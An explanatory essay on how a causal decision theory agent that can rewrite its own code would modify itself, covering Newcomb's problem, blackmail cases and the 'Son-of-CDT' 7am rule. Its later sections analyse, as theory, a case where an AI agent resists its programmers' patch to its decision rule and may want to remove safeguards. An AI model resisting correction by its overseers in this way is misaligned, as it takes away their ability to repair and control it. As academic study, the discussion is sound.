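# Can a causal decision-maker repair itself? Self-modification and commitments made before the change

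## What is a causal decision-maker, and why would it want to change itself?

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational agent should pick the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predictions. Economists and statisticians reason in much the same way, usually without using the name.

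An agent that follows causal decision theory can sometimes foresee that doing so will turn out badly. By the theory's own standard, it should then arrange to behave differently later. A person might do this by signing a contract or handing the car keys to a friend. A program with access to its own code could rewrite the part that makes the decisions.

### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz assigns numbers to the example in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Passing is worth 5 to her if she goes out and 1 if she studies, while failing is worth −2 if she goes out and −8 if she studies. Going out is better whether she passes or fails,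 but her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and only 20% if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of going out is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Nobody disputes that the probabilities should move with the act here, because studying helps to bring about passing. The dispute concerns acts that go along with a good state of the world without bringing it about. CDT lets the probabilities move only where the act causes the change. David Lewis's version of the formula, from 1981, is:

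EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

A is the act, and each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now. A K might include, for example, "I will pass only if I study." The agent has no influence over which K is true, so P(K) is the same for every act, and the hypotheses contain all of the act's causal influence. Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed using the probability that a state *would* obtain *if* the agent performed A. That probability differs from the plain probability of the state only when performing A would affect whether the state obtains. In ordinary cases the two versions recommend the same act.

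### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that drew attention to this issue, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. Beforehand, a predictor (an agent that acts on a forecast of what another agent will do) examined the chooser. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has a very good record, the chooser knows all of this, and nobody can change the contents now.

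| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. The choice cannot cause the million to appear or vanish, so a CDT agent uses the same *p* for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. The CDT agent therefore takes both, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

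A competent predictor will foresee this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. Agents who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while agents who take one get $990,000. With these prizes, agents who take one box do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Defenders of CDT don't think these figures settle anything. Schwarz asks the reader to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, and it would be strange to ignore advice that one can work out without receiving it. The philosopher James Joyce addresses the one-boxers' wealth through a character, Rachel, who takes both boxes and is asked whether she wishes she were more like her rich friend Irene.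 She does, but Irene's options were better than hers, since Irene had a million dollars in front of her before choosing. As Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* quotes the passage, Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports no consensus on which theory is right, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, offers a new defence of taking both boxes after what he counts as fifty-seven years of deadlock. (He makes an exception for a predictor that works by simulating the chooser's thoughts. A chooser who might be the simulation can cause the box to be filled, so CDT itself favours one box.) In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% of philosophers favoured one box (*Survey Results*) and 39% favoured both. Among the 48 decision theorists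 who answered, 73% favoured both and 21% favoured one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). So the agent that takes both boxes and misses the million is following what most specialists regard as the right rule for the moment of choice.

### The same reasoning under threat

When the predictor is hostile, this reasoning leads to worse losses than missing out on a stranger's gift. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a case it names counterfactual blackmail.

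An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest AI researcher who is very good at predicting what AI systems will do obtains the agent's source code. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher is a threatener, meaning an agent that undertakes to cause harm unless it gets what it demands. The researcher is cautious, however, and will release the virus only if quite sure that the artificial agent will pay.

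Once the virus has been released, nothing the agent does can change that. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can predict this by reading the agent's code, and so releases the virus and collects the money.

Now suppose the code belonged to an agent that would refuse. Releasing the virus would then cost the researcher $150 million and bring in nothing, so the researcher doesn't release it and the agent loses nothing. The agent that would refuse ends up $100 million better off than the one that pays, even though the one that pays made the sensible choice whenever it had one.

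Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor for simplicity, but the result can hold even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. If the researcher releases the virus against payers with probability *a* and against refusers with probability *b*, and the damage is exactly $150 million, then payers lose $100 million × *a* on average and refusers lose $150 million × *b*. Refusers do better whenever *b* is less than two thirds of *a*. Refusing is therefore the better policy if the researcher can usually tell the two kinds of agent apart, but not if the researcher can barely do so.

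Schwarz thinks none of this makes refusal rational. In his essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar and will never face a similar case. He says that person should of course pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that agents known to refuse will face fewer blackmailers, but he suggests building such an agent by leaving CDT alone and making the agent so vengeful that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Both sides therefore agree that being a known refuser helps, but they disagree about whether to call the refusal rational once a threat has arrived. An agent planning before any threat exists can want to be a refuser without settling that question.

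### Buying a commitment

Such an agent wants a commitment, a step that fixes its later behaviour even if it would then prefer to do otherwise. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. He calls it uncontroversial that someone who knows they will face Newcomb's problem, and who can commit to taking only one box before the prediction, should do so.

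The reason is entirely causal. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into a stage before the predictor has gathered its information and a stage after. In the first stage, the agent can still influence what the predictor finds, so it should commit to one box to get the million into the opaque box. In the second stage, it no longer has that influence, so an agent that never committed should take both boxes. CDT gives both pieces of advice. Facing a 99% predictor, an uncommitted CDT agent expects $11,000 and a committed one $990,000, so the commitment is worth up to $979,000 beforehand. In the blackmail case, an agent certain that the researcher will read its code tomorrow, and that it would pay the blackmail, should be willing to give up to $100 million today for a reliable way to make itself refuse.

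The same agent will later regret paying to constrain its choice. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent pays an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and shoot the agent if it takes the second box. By the time the agent chooses, the boxes are already full or empty, so it would pay another $100 to make the assistant leave. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that sets an agent against its later self is a poor candidate for the theory of rationality. Burgess accepts the inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational.

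Whether a commitment benefits an agent also depends on whom the agent will encounter. Schwarz describes a demon who puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both of this demon's boxes, but a person who has committed to one-boxing in the original problem gets $1,000, while a person who has not gets $1,001,000. No one can say that a blanket commitment is beneficial without some idea of which predictors exist. In the blackmail case, the agent does have some idea, because the researcher has an ordinary motive, money. Threateners can also make commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make binding commitments, which would help AI agents trust one another, may also make their threats credible. The researcher's virus is a small example, because only the victim's payment can stop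 it after its release.

### Other ways to choose

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is CDT's oldest rival. An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world, so in place of P(K) it uses the probability of each state *given* that it performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box, because it values that at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. In counterfactual blackmail, it pays, as a CDT agent does, because it has already seen that the virus is out, and given that, paying is better news than refusing. EDT also has a weakness that CDT lacks. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. It receives a letter asking for $100 million from a researcher who knows the truth and would send the letter only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An EDT agent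 pays, because paying would be proof that there is no scandal. A CDT agent refuses, because paying does nothing to prevent one.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer theories that includes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, yet it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer to the same sum. An LDT agent takes one box because it treats the forecast as changing with its choice, and it refuses the blackmailer for the same reason. To choose this way, the agent must work out what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have.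 Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to do this.

Updateless choice instead changes the standpoint from which the agent judges. A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from an earlier standpoint and keeps to it whatever it then observes. Before any virus exists, "refuse if the virus appears" is the better policy because it keeps the virus from appearing, so the agent refuses even when it sees a live virus. Most versions of LDT are updateless, but an agent can be updateless and still count only causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes one box if it judges from before the predictor's examination and both if it judges from afterwards.

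A CDT agent can foresee its problem without accepting any of these theories. If it applies its own formula early enough, it can calculate the value of becoming an agent that refuses blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein consider the suggestion that programmers could therefore leave a capable system to fix the flaw itself. They reject it, arguing that the agent would adopt a rule under which it still gives in to blackmailers who work from a copy of its original code. The suggestion deserves fuller examination, including whether an agent that can foresee this weakness can also remove it.

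## What would a causal agent turn itself into?

An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule has to choose which rule to adopt, and CDT applies to that choice as to any other. The agent might make only a single commitment, such as refusing one particular blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein ask which rule a CDT agent would choose if it could adopt any rule but had to keep it from then on. They answer this with a small example in which an agent plays a game against a copy of itself.

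### Playing against a copy

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent uses the same *p* for both options, so it defects, even against an exact copy that is certain to make the same choice. Two such copies get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

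Soares and Fallenstein spread the story over four times:

1. At t=1, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. At t=2, someone copies the agent.
3. At t=3, the agent and its copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. At t=4, the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

At t=1 there is only one program, and the copying will reproduce whatever the agent writes into it. If the agent leaves itself alone, both players will defect and get 1. If it makes itself cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and get 2. The rewrite causes the better result, so CDT recommends it. (This works only if the program can't tell whether it is running in the original or in the copy. If it could, a selfish agent would do better to write "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy" and collect 3.)

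The rewrite also has to survive t=3. Suppose the agent changed only its move in the game and left CDT in charge of any further rewriting. At t=3 it would calculate that deleting the change gains it 1 whatever the copy does, so it would delete the change, and so would the copy. The agent at t=1 therefore has to replace both the part of itself that plays the game and the part that decides about rewrites.

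Now suppose the agent did nothing at t=1. At t=3 there are two CDT agents, each considering the change that would have been worth making earlier. If *q* is the probability that the other one will make itself cooperate, then making the change is worth 2*q* and refusing is worth 2*q* + 1. So both refuse, defect, and get 1. If one of these identical agents made the change, the other would too, but that connection is logical, and a CDT agent considers only causal ones.

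The agent has the same preferences at t=1 and t=3 and applies Lewis's formula both times. At t=1, it is sure of a K (a hypothesis about how things depend on its act) on which the other player will run whatever program the agent writes at that time. By t=3, that K is false. The remaining hypotheses are that the other player will cooperate and that the other player will defect, and the agent's choice doesn't affect which is true.

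### The general rule

A causal counterfactual describes what would happen if an agent acted in a certain way. To construct one, a reasoner changes the act, holds fixed everything the act does not influence, and recomputes the rest. The result depends on when the reasoner does this, because the agent can influence less and less of what it cares about as other agents read its code, predict what it will do, and act on those predictions.

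Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent with a chance to rewrite itself at time *t* should make itself act, forever after, on the causal counterfactuals constructed at *t*. In the notation of Lewis's formula, an ordinary CDT agent at some later time *s* picks the act with the highest value of

Σ P<sub>s</sub>(K<sub>s</sub>) × U(A and K<sub>s</sub>)

where K<sub>s</sub> ranges over hypotheses about what the agent can influence at *s*. The rewritten agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

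Σ P<sub>t</sub>(K<sub>t</sub>) × U(π and K<sub>t</sub>)

and at *s* it does whatever that policy says to do, given what it has observed. This is the updateless agent that counts only causal effects, with its standpoint set at the moment of the rewrite. It still learns from experience, since a policy can include "sell if the price falls". But if a predictor examined it between *t* and *s*, it doesn't treat the prediction as beyond its influence just because the prediction now lies in the past.

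Such an agent refuses a blackmailer who first reads its code after *t*, but still pays one who copied the code before *t*.

As Arbital points out, the agent can write down the general method at *t* and leave its later self to work out what the method implies when a problem arrives. It therefore doesn't need a list of the predictors and blackmailers it will meet.

### A target that drifts

What an agent aims at depends on how it constructs counterfactuals as well as on its preferences. In the copying example, the agent's preferences never change, yet it wants the rewrite at t=1 and refuses it at t=3. Soares and Fallenstein therefore use the term "optimization target" for the two together. A CDT agent's target changes over time because the agent keeps constructing its counterfactuals afresh from the present moment. At t=1 it can foresee that its later self will aim at something else, and by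 its standard at t=1, that change is worth preventing.

The rewrite prevents further drift but doesn't undo earlier drift. An agent has reason to get better at hitting its current target, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that it has no comparable reason to adopt a different one. They conclude that the designers of a self-modifying system must get its counterfactuals right as well as its preferences. They say evidential decision theory has a similar instability.

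A defender of CDT can refuse to call this drift, because on Burgess's two-stage view it is the agent's situation that has changed. Arbital replies by comparing the agent to people who pay $1 to throw a switch and then another $1 to throw it back, which behavioural economists regard as a sign of irrationality. New information can justify a change of mind, but an agent with constant values should not be able to *predict* that it will reverse its preferences, and the CDT agent at t=1 can. Both sides can agree that the agent will rewrite itself at t=1 if it is able to, even if they don't settle this dispute.

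### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the general question in 1982. In a passage quoted in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), he observes that choosing a decision method for a series of problems "is itself a decision problem". A sufficiently general rule can therefore be used to evaluate itself. It will recommend itself for some series of problems and a rival for others.

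In Meacham's precise version of the test, a rule recommends itself, given an agent's beliefs and values, if the behaviour of someone who follows it is among the behaviours that the rule ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or lapse from the rule, since even an agent with full confidence in the rule's advice might want to guard against those. CDT can still fail the test, as he shows with Satan's Apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.

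Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes by going faster and faster. Eating a piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is thrown out of Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any one piece can't change whether the number she accepts is finite or infinite. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Someone who stopped after a hundred pieces would get very nearly 1, so by CDT's own accounting Eve would do better as that person than as a causal decision-maker. The story involves no predictor or copy, so an agent whose code nobody else can read may still have reason to change its rule.

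Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not CDT. If she could irrevocably choose a plan at the start, CDT would allow her to choose a finite number of pieces. Meacham thinks this excuses the theory too easily and argues against the principle behind it. The disagreement makes little practical difference for a program that can rewrite itself, because such a program can bind itself and CDT recommends that it do so.

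Burgess's 2004 paper on Newcomb's problem introduced timing into the discussion. Soares and Fallenstein cite it for the claim that a CDT agent will pay for the chance to commit, which they treat as another way to describe preventing drift.

A rule that recommends itself may still be terrible. Arbital gives the example of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent with this rule would pick Alphabetical Decision Theory over Causal Decision Theory or Logical Decision Theory.

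### The 7am rule

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, as Arbital presents it, a CDT agent gains the power at 7am to rewrite its code, and later faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor called Omega.

Suppose the agent rewrites its code at 7am. If Omega scans the agent at 8am, it scans the new code, so writing "take one box" causes Omega to put in the million, and the agent expects $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If Omega scanned the agent at 6am, the rewrite comes too late to affect what is in the box, and the usual argument for taking both boxes applies. The agent therefore writes a rule that takes one box if the scan came after 7am and both if it came before.

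The time of the scan matters even if Omega knows exactly as much in both cases. A good predictor will foresee the rewrite and its consequences from a 6am scan. The agent still treats the two cases differently, because its decision at 7am affects what Omega finds at 8am but not what Omega found at 6am. Likewise, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the rewritten agent cooperates with a clone made after 7am but defects against one made before, even though the older clone, if it could also rewrite itself at 7am, will have made the same changes.

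Logical decision theorists call the result Son-of-CDT. Arbital, using an example in which the agent modifies itself at 7am, summarises it as logical decision theory (LDT) for correlations that formed after 7am and CDT for those that formed earlier. Yudkowsky at first doubted it deserved a name, because he wasn't sure CDT would appear anywhere outside the theories of human philosophers.

A CDT agent wouldn't expect to make more money by leaving out the exception and adopting LDT whole, even though agents that take one box get rich from the 6am Omega too. The contents of that Omega's box depend on a 6am scan, so the CDT agent reasons that installing an LDT successor at 7am won't fill it. If installing a successor did make Omega scan again and make a new prediction, that prediction would come after 7am, and the rule with the exception would take one box, just as LDT would.

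The reply does have some force against an agent that can't write its own rule. Suppose the agent could only keep CDT or adopt LDT in full, and that Omega never errs. Adopting LDT would gain it $999,000 on every problem where the scan comes after the change and, by its own calculation, cost it $1,000 on every problem where the scan came before. It would adopt LDT unless it expected more than 999 early scans for each late one. The reply fails against an agent that can write any rule, because that agent can have the $999,000 without giving up the $1,000.

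### Why later successors keep the same date

The rewritten agent may rewrite itself again or build other agents. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, all these descendants keep the dividing line at the moment the original CDT agent first wrote the new code, rather than moving it to the moment of their own creation. If the original agent had delayed its first rewrite, the line would be later.

The rewritten agent judges everything from 7am, including designs for a successor. Suppose it builds one at noon, and the successor may face an Omega that scanned the agent at 9am. A successor with a noon dividing line would treat that scan as beyond its influence and take both boxes. Judged from 7am, this is a mistake, because the policy the agent adopted at 7am covers what its successors will do. A 9am scan reveals that policy to Omega, so a policy of building successors that take one box causes Omega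 to fill the box. Moving the line back before 7am would also look like a mistake, since the successor would then give up $1,000 against an Omega that made its scan at 6am. Only a successor with its line at exactly 7am does what the agent wants in both cases.

Son-of-CDT therefore recommends itself where CDT did not. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies this kind of persistence, called "tiling", and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Tiling matters for safety because an AI system that starts out with a safeguard may later have reason to remove it. Son-of-CDT's blind spot for everything before 7am also persists. No later generation has a reason to remove it, however capable it becomes, because each generation judges the removal by the standard that created the blind spot.

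### One rule or many?

Yudkowsky holds that Son-of-CDT is one particular algorithm and that CDT agents should converge on building it. Michael Cohen, in an exchange with him, objected that the successor could be anything. A CDT agent builds whatever successor it expects to do best, and which one does best depends on what other agents will be around. If powerful future agents will treat one kind of successor fairly and exploit the others, a CDT agent that foresees this will build that kind.

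Cohen also doubted that anyone could identify the "sons" in order to exploit them. Some human reasoned causally long before AI systems existed, so every AI system comes after a CDT agent of some sort. A policy of exploiting whatever comes after a CDT agent would apply to everyone, and a CDT agent could design its successor to avoid a narrower policy. Yudkowsky answered that ancestry is irrelevant, because the name refers to an algorithm with definite properties.

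The two of them make different assumptions about how other agents will treat the successor. Yudkowsky's claim holds if those agents respond only to what the successor does or would do. Arbital calls such problems fair. In a fair problem, a successor can get better treatment only by behaving differently, and Son-of-CDT already follows the policy that looks best to the CDT agent at 7am. The agent therefore can't expect any other rule to do better, though it can expect a rule that behaves identically to do equally well.

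Cohen's objection needs agents that care about more than behaviour, and it needs the CDT agent to have some idea of what they will reward. Arbital describes a predictor of this kind, Upsilon, which fills the opaque box only for agents that choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by alphabetical order. An agent that takes one box for any other reason finds it empty. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon would have a perfectly good causal reason to write alphabetical order into its successor for that one choice. (It would be unwise to go further, since "pay" comes before "refuse".)

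Cohen seems right that we can't predict what a CDT agent's successor will look like without knowing what the agent expects. Even in fair problems, the successor's behaviour will vary with those expectations. An agent that expected to meet mainly Schwarz's demon, which rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, would write a policy of taking both. But this changes only the beliefs that go into the formula, not the formula itself. An agent with no particular evidence about predictors like Upsilon has little reason to design its successor for them, since for all it knows, as many punish alphabetical choosers as reward them. The 7am rule is then a reasonable guess at what the agent would write.

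Yudkowsky added that Son-of-CDT is only as well defined as CDT, and Soares and Fallenstein consider CDT underspecified. The theory needs a causal model in which the agent's action is a single point where one can intervene, but a real machine's action comes from many transistors, perhaps spread over several computers. Two CDT agents that drew the boundary around "my action" in different places could disagree about what they could influence at 7am, and they would then write different successors.

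## Why would the rewritten agent still pay some threateners?

Son-of-CDT still pays a blackmailer who works from the agent's original code. Soares and Fallenstein show why with a second blackmail story, the retro blackmail problem.

### The researcher with the old code

The virus, the cautious researcher and the sums are the same as in counterfactual blackmail: $150 million in damage to each side unless the agent pays $100 million. The difference lies in the order of events:

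1. Programmers write the agent, which starts out following CDT.
2. The researcher gets hold of this original code.
3. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The researcher, going by the original code, decides whether to release the virus.
5. If the virus is out, the agent either pays or suffers the damage.

The agent knows all this at step 3. The researcher knows that the agent has had a chance to rewrite itself but hasn't seen what it did. The researcher must therefore work out from the old code both whether the agent rewrote itself and whether the resulting agent will pay. As before, the researcher is a perfect predictor.

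The rewrite on offer, which we'll call "the patch", makes the agent refuse every demand of this kind, even when a virus is already live. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should obviously accept the patch. The researcher would then see from the original code that this program patches itself and refuses to pay, and would not release the virus.

A CDT agent turns the patch down. To see why, it helps to separate the agent from what Soares and Fallenstein call an "instance" of it. This is the run of the original code, on a computer or only in the researcher's head, from which the researcher learns what the agent will do. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are:

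| | Instance would decline the patch, so the virus comes | Instance would accept the patch, so no virus comes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the patch | 150 | 0 |
| Agent declines the patch | 100 | 0 |

Let *r* be the agent's probability that the instance would decline. The agent expects to lose $150*r* million if it accepts the patch and $100*r* million if it doesn't. If it thinks the instance is equally likely to accept or decline, those losses are $75 million and $50 million. The patch looks worse to the agent unless *r* = 0, in which case the two options look equally good.

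The agent uses the same *r* in both rows because nothing it does at step 3 can change the code the researcher already has. A CDT agent reasons the same way in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box play the role that the instance's choice plays here.

The sums don't change if the agent has already rewritten itself for other reasons and become Son-of-CDT. That agent compares whole policies from the moment of its rewrite, but a policy of refusing if the virus appears still costs 150*r*, and a policy of paying still costs 100*r*. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT therefore solves ordinary blackmail but fails at retro blackmail.

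### No moment early enough

It might seem that the agent was merely too slow, and that a rewrite before the theft would have saved it. This depends on what the researcher steals. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on its first day, and a year later the researcher finds the original code on an old backup. The rewrite did nothing to the backup. A CDT agent that foresees this on its first day does the same sum and leaves itself willing to pay anyone who works from the original. (It would happily delete the backup if it could find it.)

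Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent would decline the patch at any time from its creation onwards. This is a problem for Burgess's two-stage defence of CDT, because in retro blackmail the agent never has an early stage in which it can influence the predictor. Its programmers, who chose the original code, did have such a stage, and according to CDT they should have written a program that refuses to pay.

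Son-of-CDT ignores predictions made before the rewrite. A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* concludes from this that a CDT agent cannot fix itself, because it was born with "too dumb of a prior for even self-modification to save ...".

The word "prior" may not be quite right, since it suggests that the agent starts with mistaken beliefs. In retro blackmail, the agent's beliefs can be perfectly accurate.

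### Paying to stay vulnerable

If the patch looks worse by $50*r* million, the agent should be willing to pay any smaller sum to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that the agent might pay $49 million, which applies when *r* = 1 and the agent is certain that the instance would decline. After paying that and then the researcher, it would have lost $149 million. By its own reckoning it would have saved $1 million, because it expected to lose $150 million with the patch.

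The agent can be certain that the instance declines the patch even while it is still making its own choice. It knows that the instance runs the same code and faces the same question, so if it accepted, the instance would presumably have accepted too. But a CDT agent counts only causal connections, so when it considers accepting, it changes its own choice and leaves the instance's alone. Accepting while the instance declines would lose $150 million, so the agent declines, which in turn supports its belief that the instance does the same.

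An agent with *r* = 0 could also be consistent. If it were sure that the instance would accept, both options would cost nothing, and it might arbitrarily accept. But any doubt would make declining look better, and an agent that knows this about itself has reason to expect the instance to decline too. Soares and Fallenstein say only that *r* could be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph (a diagram of what influences what). An agent that suspected that the researcher had some other program's code might put *r* at 0.2, and would then pay up to $10 million to avoid the patch.

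When *r* is 1 and the instance declines, the agent is right about the instance and about the virus. Any mistake is in what it imagines would happen if it chose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same thing in the story of a man who learns that Death, a perfect predictor, will come for him tomorrow. If he follows CDT, he fully believes that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, yet he compares the cities as though Death's location did not depend on his choice.

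### The same decision under LDT

Soares and Fallenstein write out the agent's reasoning as a monologue, alongside a rival monologue. Both speakers want to lose as little money as possible, and both know that the researcher will decide what to do based on an instance of the original code. The CDT speaker treats the instance's choice as independent of its own. The rival reasons that because the instance runs the same code as the rival does, the instance will consider the same patch and reach the same conclusion. The rival therefore accepts the patch, because then the virus never appears, whereas declining would lose it $100 million.

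This speaker, who reasons as an LDT agent would, compares only the top right and bottom left cells of the table. With a perfect predictor, the outcomes in the other two cells can't happen, because in each of them the agent and the instance choose differently. The CDT agent's whole case against the patch depends on the top left cell, where the researcher predicts payment and the agent then refuses.

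Declining the patch does *dominate* accepting it if we hold the instance's choice fixed, since declining is then sometimes better and never worse. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this as separate evidence for CDT. They argue that each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance. If we instead hold fixed that the instance and the agent choose alike, accepting the patch is better. The dominance argument therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of what to hold fixed.

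The problem is fair in Arbital's sense, since any program that predictably refuses to pay escapes the virus, whatever its reasons. A defender of CDT could still complain that the researcher judges the agent on a program it may no longer run. But the agent is still running the original code when it considers the patch, so its choice and the instance's are linked about as closely as they can be without causation. The link would be looser if the agent had meanwhile learned things that the researcher couldn't foresee.

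A better reply for the defender is the standard view, which Schwarz shares, that irrational agents sometimes do better than rational ones. On this view, the CDT agent is unlucky to face such a researcher but makes no mistake. Retro blackmail makes the view harder to accept, because its defenders can usually add that a rational agent can make itself usefully irrational beforehand, and here the agent won't. But the case doesn't refute the view, since someone who thinks it rational to pay once the virus is out can consistently think it rational to decline a patch that seems certain to cost more.

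An LDT agent doesn't need the patch, because it would refuse to pay anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it wouldn't want to turn itself into a CDT agent temporarily when a blackmail letter arrived. An algorithm that did that would attract more letters.

### When someone else offers the repair

Suppose the programmers notice the weakness and offer the patch themselves. The agent calculates that the patch would cost it up to $50 million, so it has a reason to refuse. This is worse than merely failing to think of the repair. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT tells an agent to resist some attempts to improve how it makes decisions.

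How hard the agent would resist depends on how likely it thinks retro blackmail is. If it puts the chance at one in a thousand and *r* at 1, avoiding the patch is worth $50,000 to it. It could easily expect to lose more than that by quarreling with its programmers, in which case it would let them proceed. It would also welcome most of a broader repair, since it wants to refuse threateners who read its code from now on. It would object only to the part that covers threateners with the old code.

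Explaining the problem to the agent may make things worse. If the programmers show it that the researcher's instance is an exact copy of it, facing exactly the same choice, they give it grounds to raise *r* towards 1, which makes the patch look worse. No fact about that copy will change the agent's mind as long as it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

However, the agent is sometimes right to resist the patch. If the researcher doesn't know the programmers are coming, the forecast is based on what the agent would do if left alone, and that agent would decline the patch and pay. The researcher therefore releases the virus, and the patched agent loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein accept the parallel conclusion for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If someone can reprogram an agent after the copying and before the game, CDT is right that they should make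 it defect, because the change affects only one of the two players and there is no longer any reason to expect them to act alike.

A repair from outside thus prevents retro blackmail only if the researcher's forecast takes the programmers into account. In that case, an agent that cannot block the patch is better off than one that can. The researcher foresees that the first agent will be patched and doesn't release the virus. If the code shows that the agent would successfully fight off its programmers, the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million.

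### Three kinds of earlier commitment

The phrase "commitments that already exist" can mean three different things in the claim that a rewritten CDT agent remains vulnerable to them. In one of these senses, no decision theory would have helped the agent.

Suppose a fanatic released the virus years ago against whoever would one day own the largest share of the market, without caring who that was or whether they would pay. The agent is now that owner. It will lose $150 million unless it pays $100 million, so it pays. An LDT agent would also pay, because the fanatic's decision to release the virus did not depend on any forecast of the agent's behaviour. This is a blind commitment, and the agent faces the same choice as if a flood would do $150 million of damage unless it spent $100 million on a wall.

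Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same boundary with the smoking lesion puzzle. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer. They consider a CDT agent that is offered two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, made before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, made before the cancer spreads. The agent would eagerly accept the first, because it changes the prediction, and refuse the second, because giving up smoking doesn't affect the lesion. An LDT agent smokes too, since the lesion doesn't depend on its decision either causally or logically. A threatener's blind commitment is also independent of the agent's decision.

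Now suppose the researcher read the agent's original code last week, concluded that the agent would pay, and released the virus before the agent could rewrite itself. This commitment is as irrevocable as the fanatic's, but it is a forecast-based commitment, meaning that the researcher made it because of a forecast of what the agent would do. If the original agent had been one that refuses to pay, the researcher would not have released the virus.

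Finally, the researcher may hold the original code but not yet have decided. This is a pending threat, as in the retro blackmail problem as Soares and Fallenstein state it. The agent can no longer change the evidence that will determine the researcher's decision.

With a perfect predictor, the losses in millions of dollars are:

| | CDT agent, rewritten or not | Agent that followed LDT from the start |
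|---|---|---|
| Blind commitment | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast-based commitment | 100 | 0 |
| Pending threat, original code in hand | 100 | 0 |

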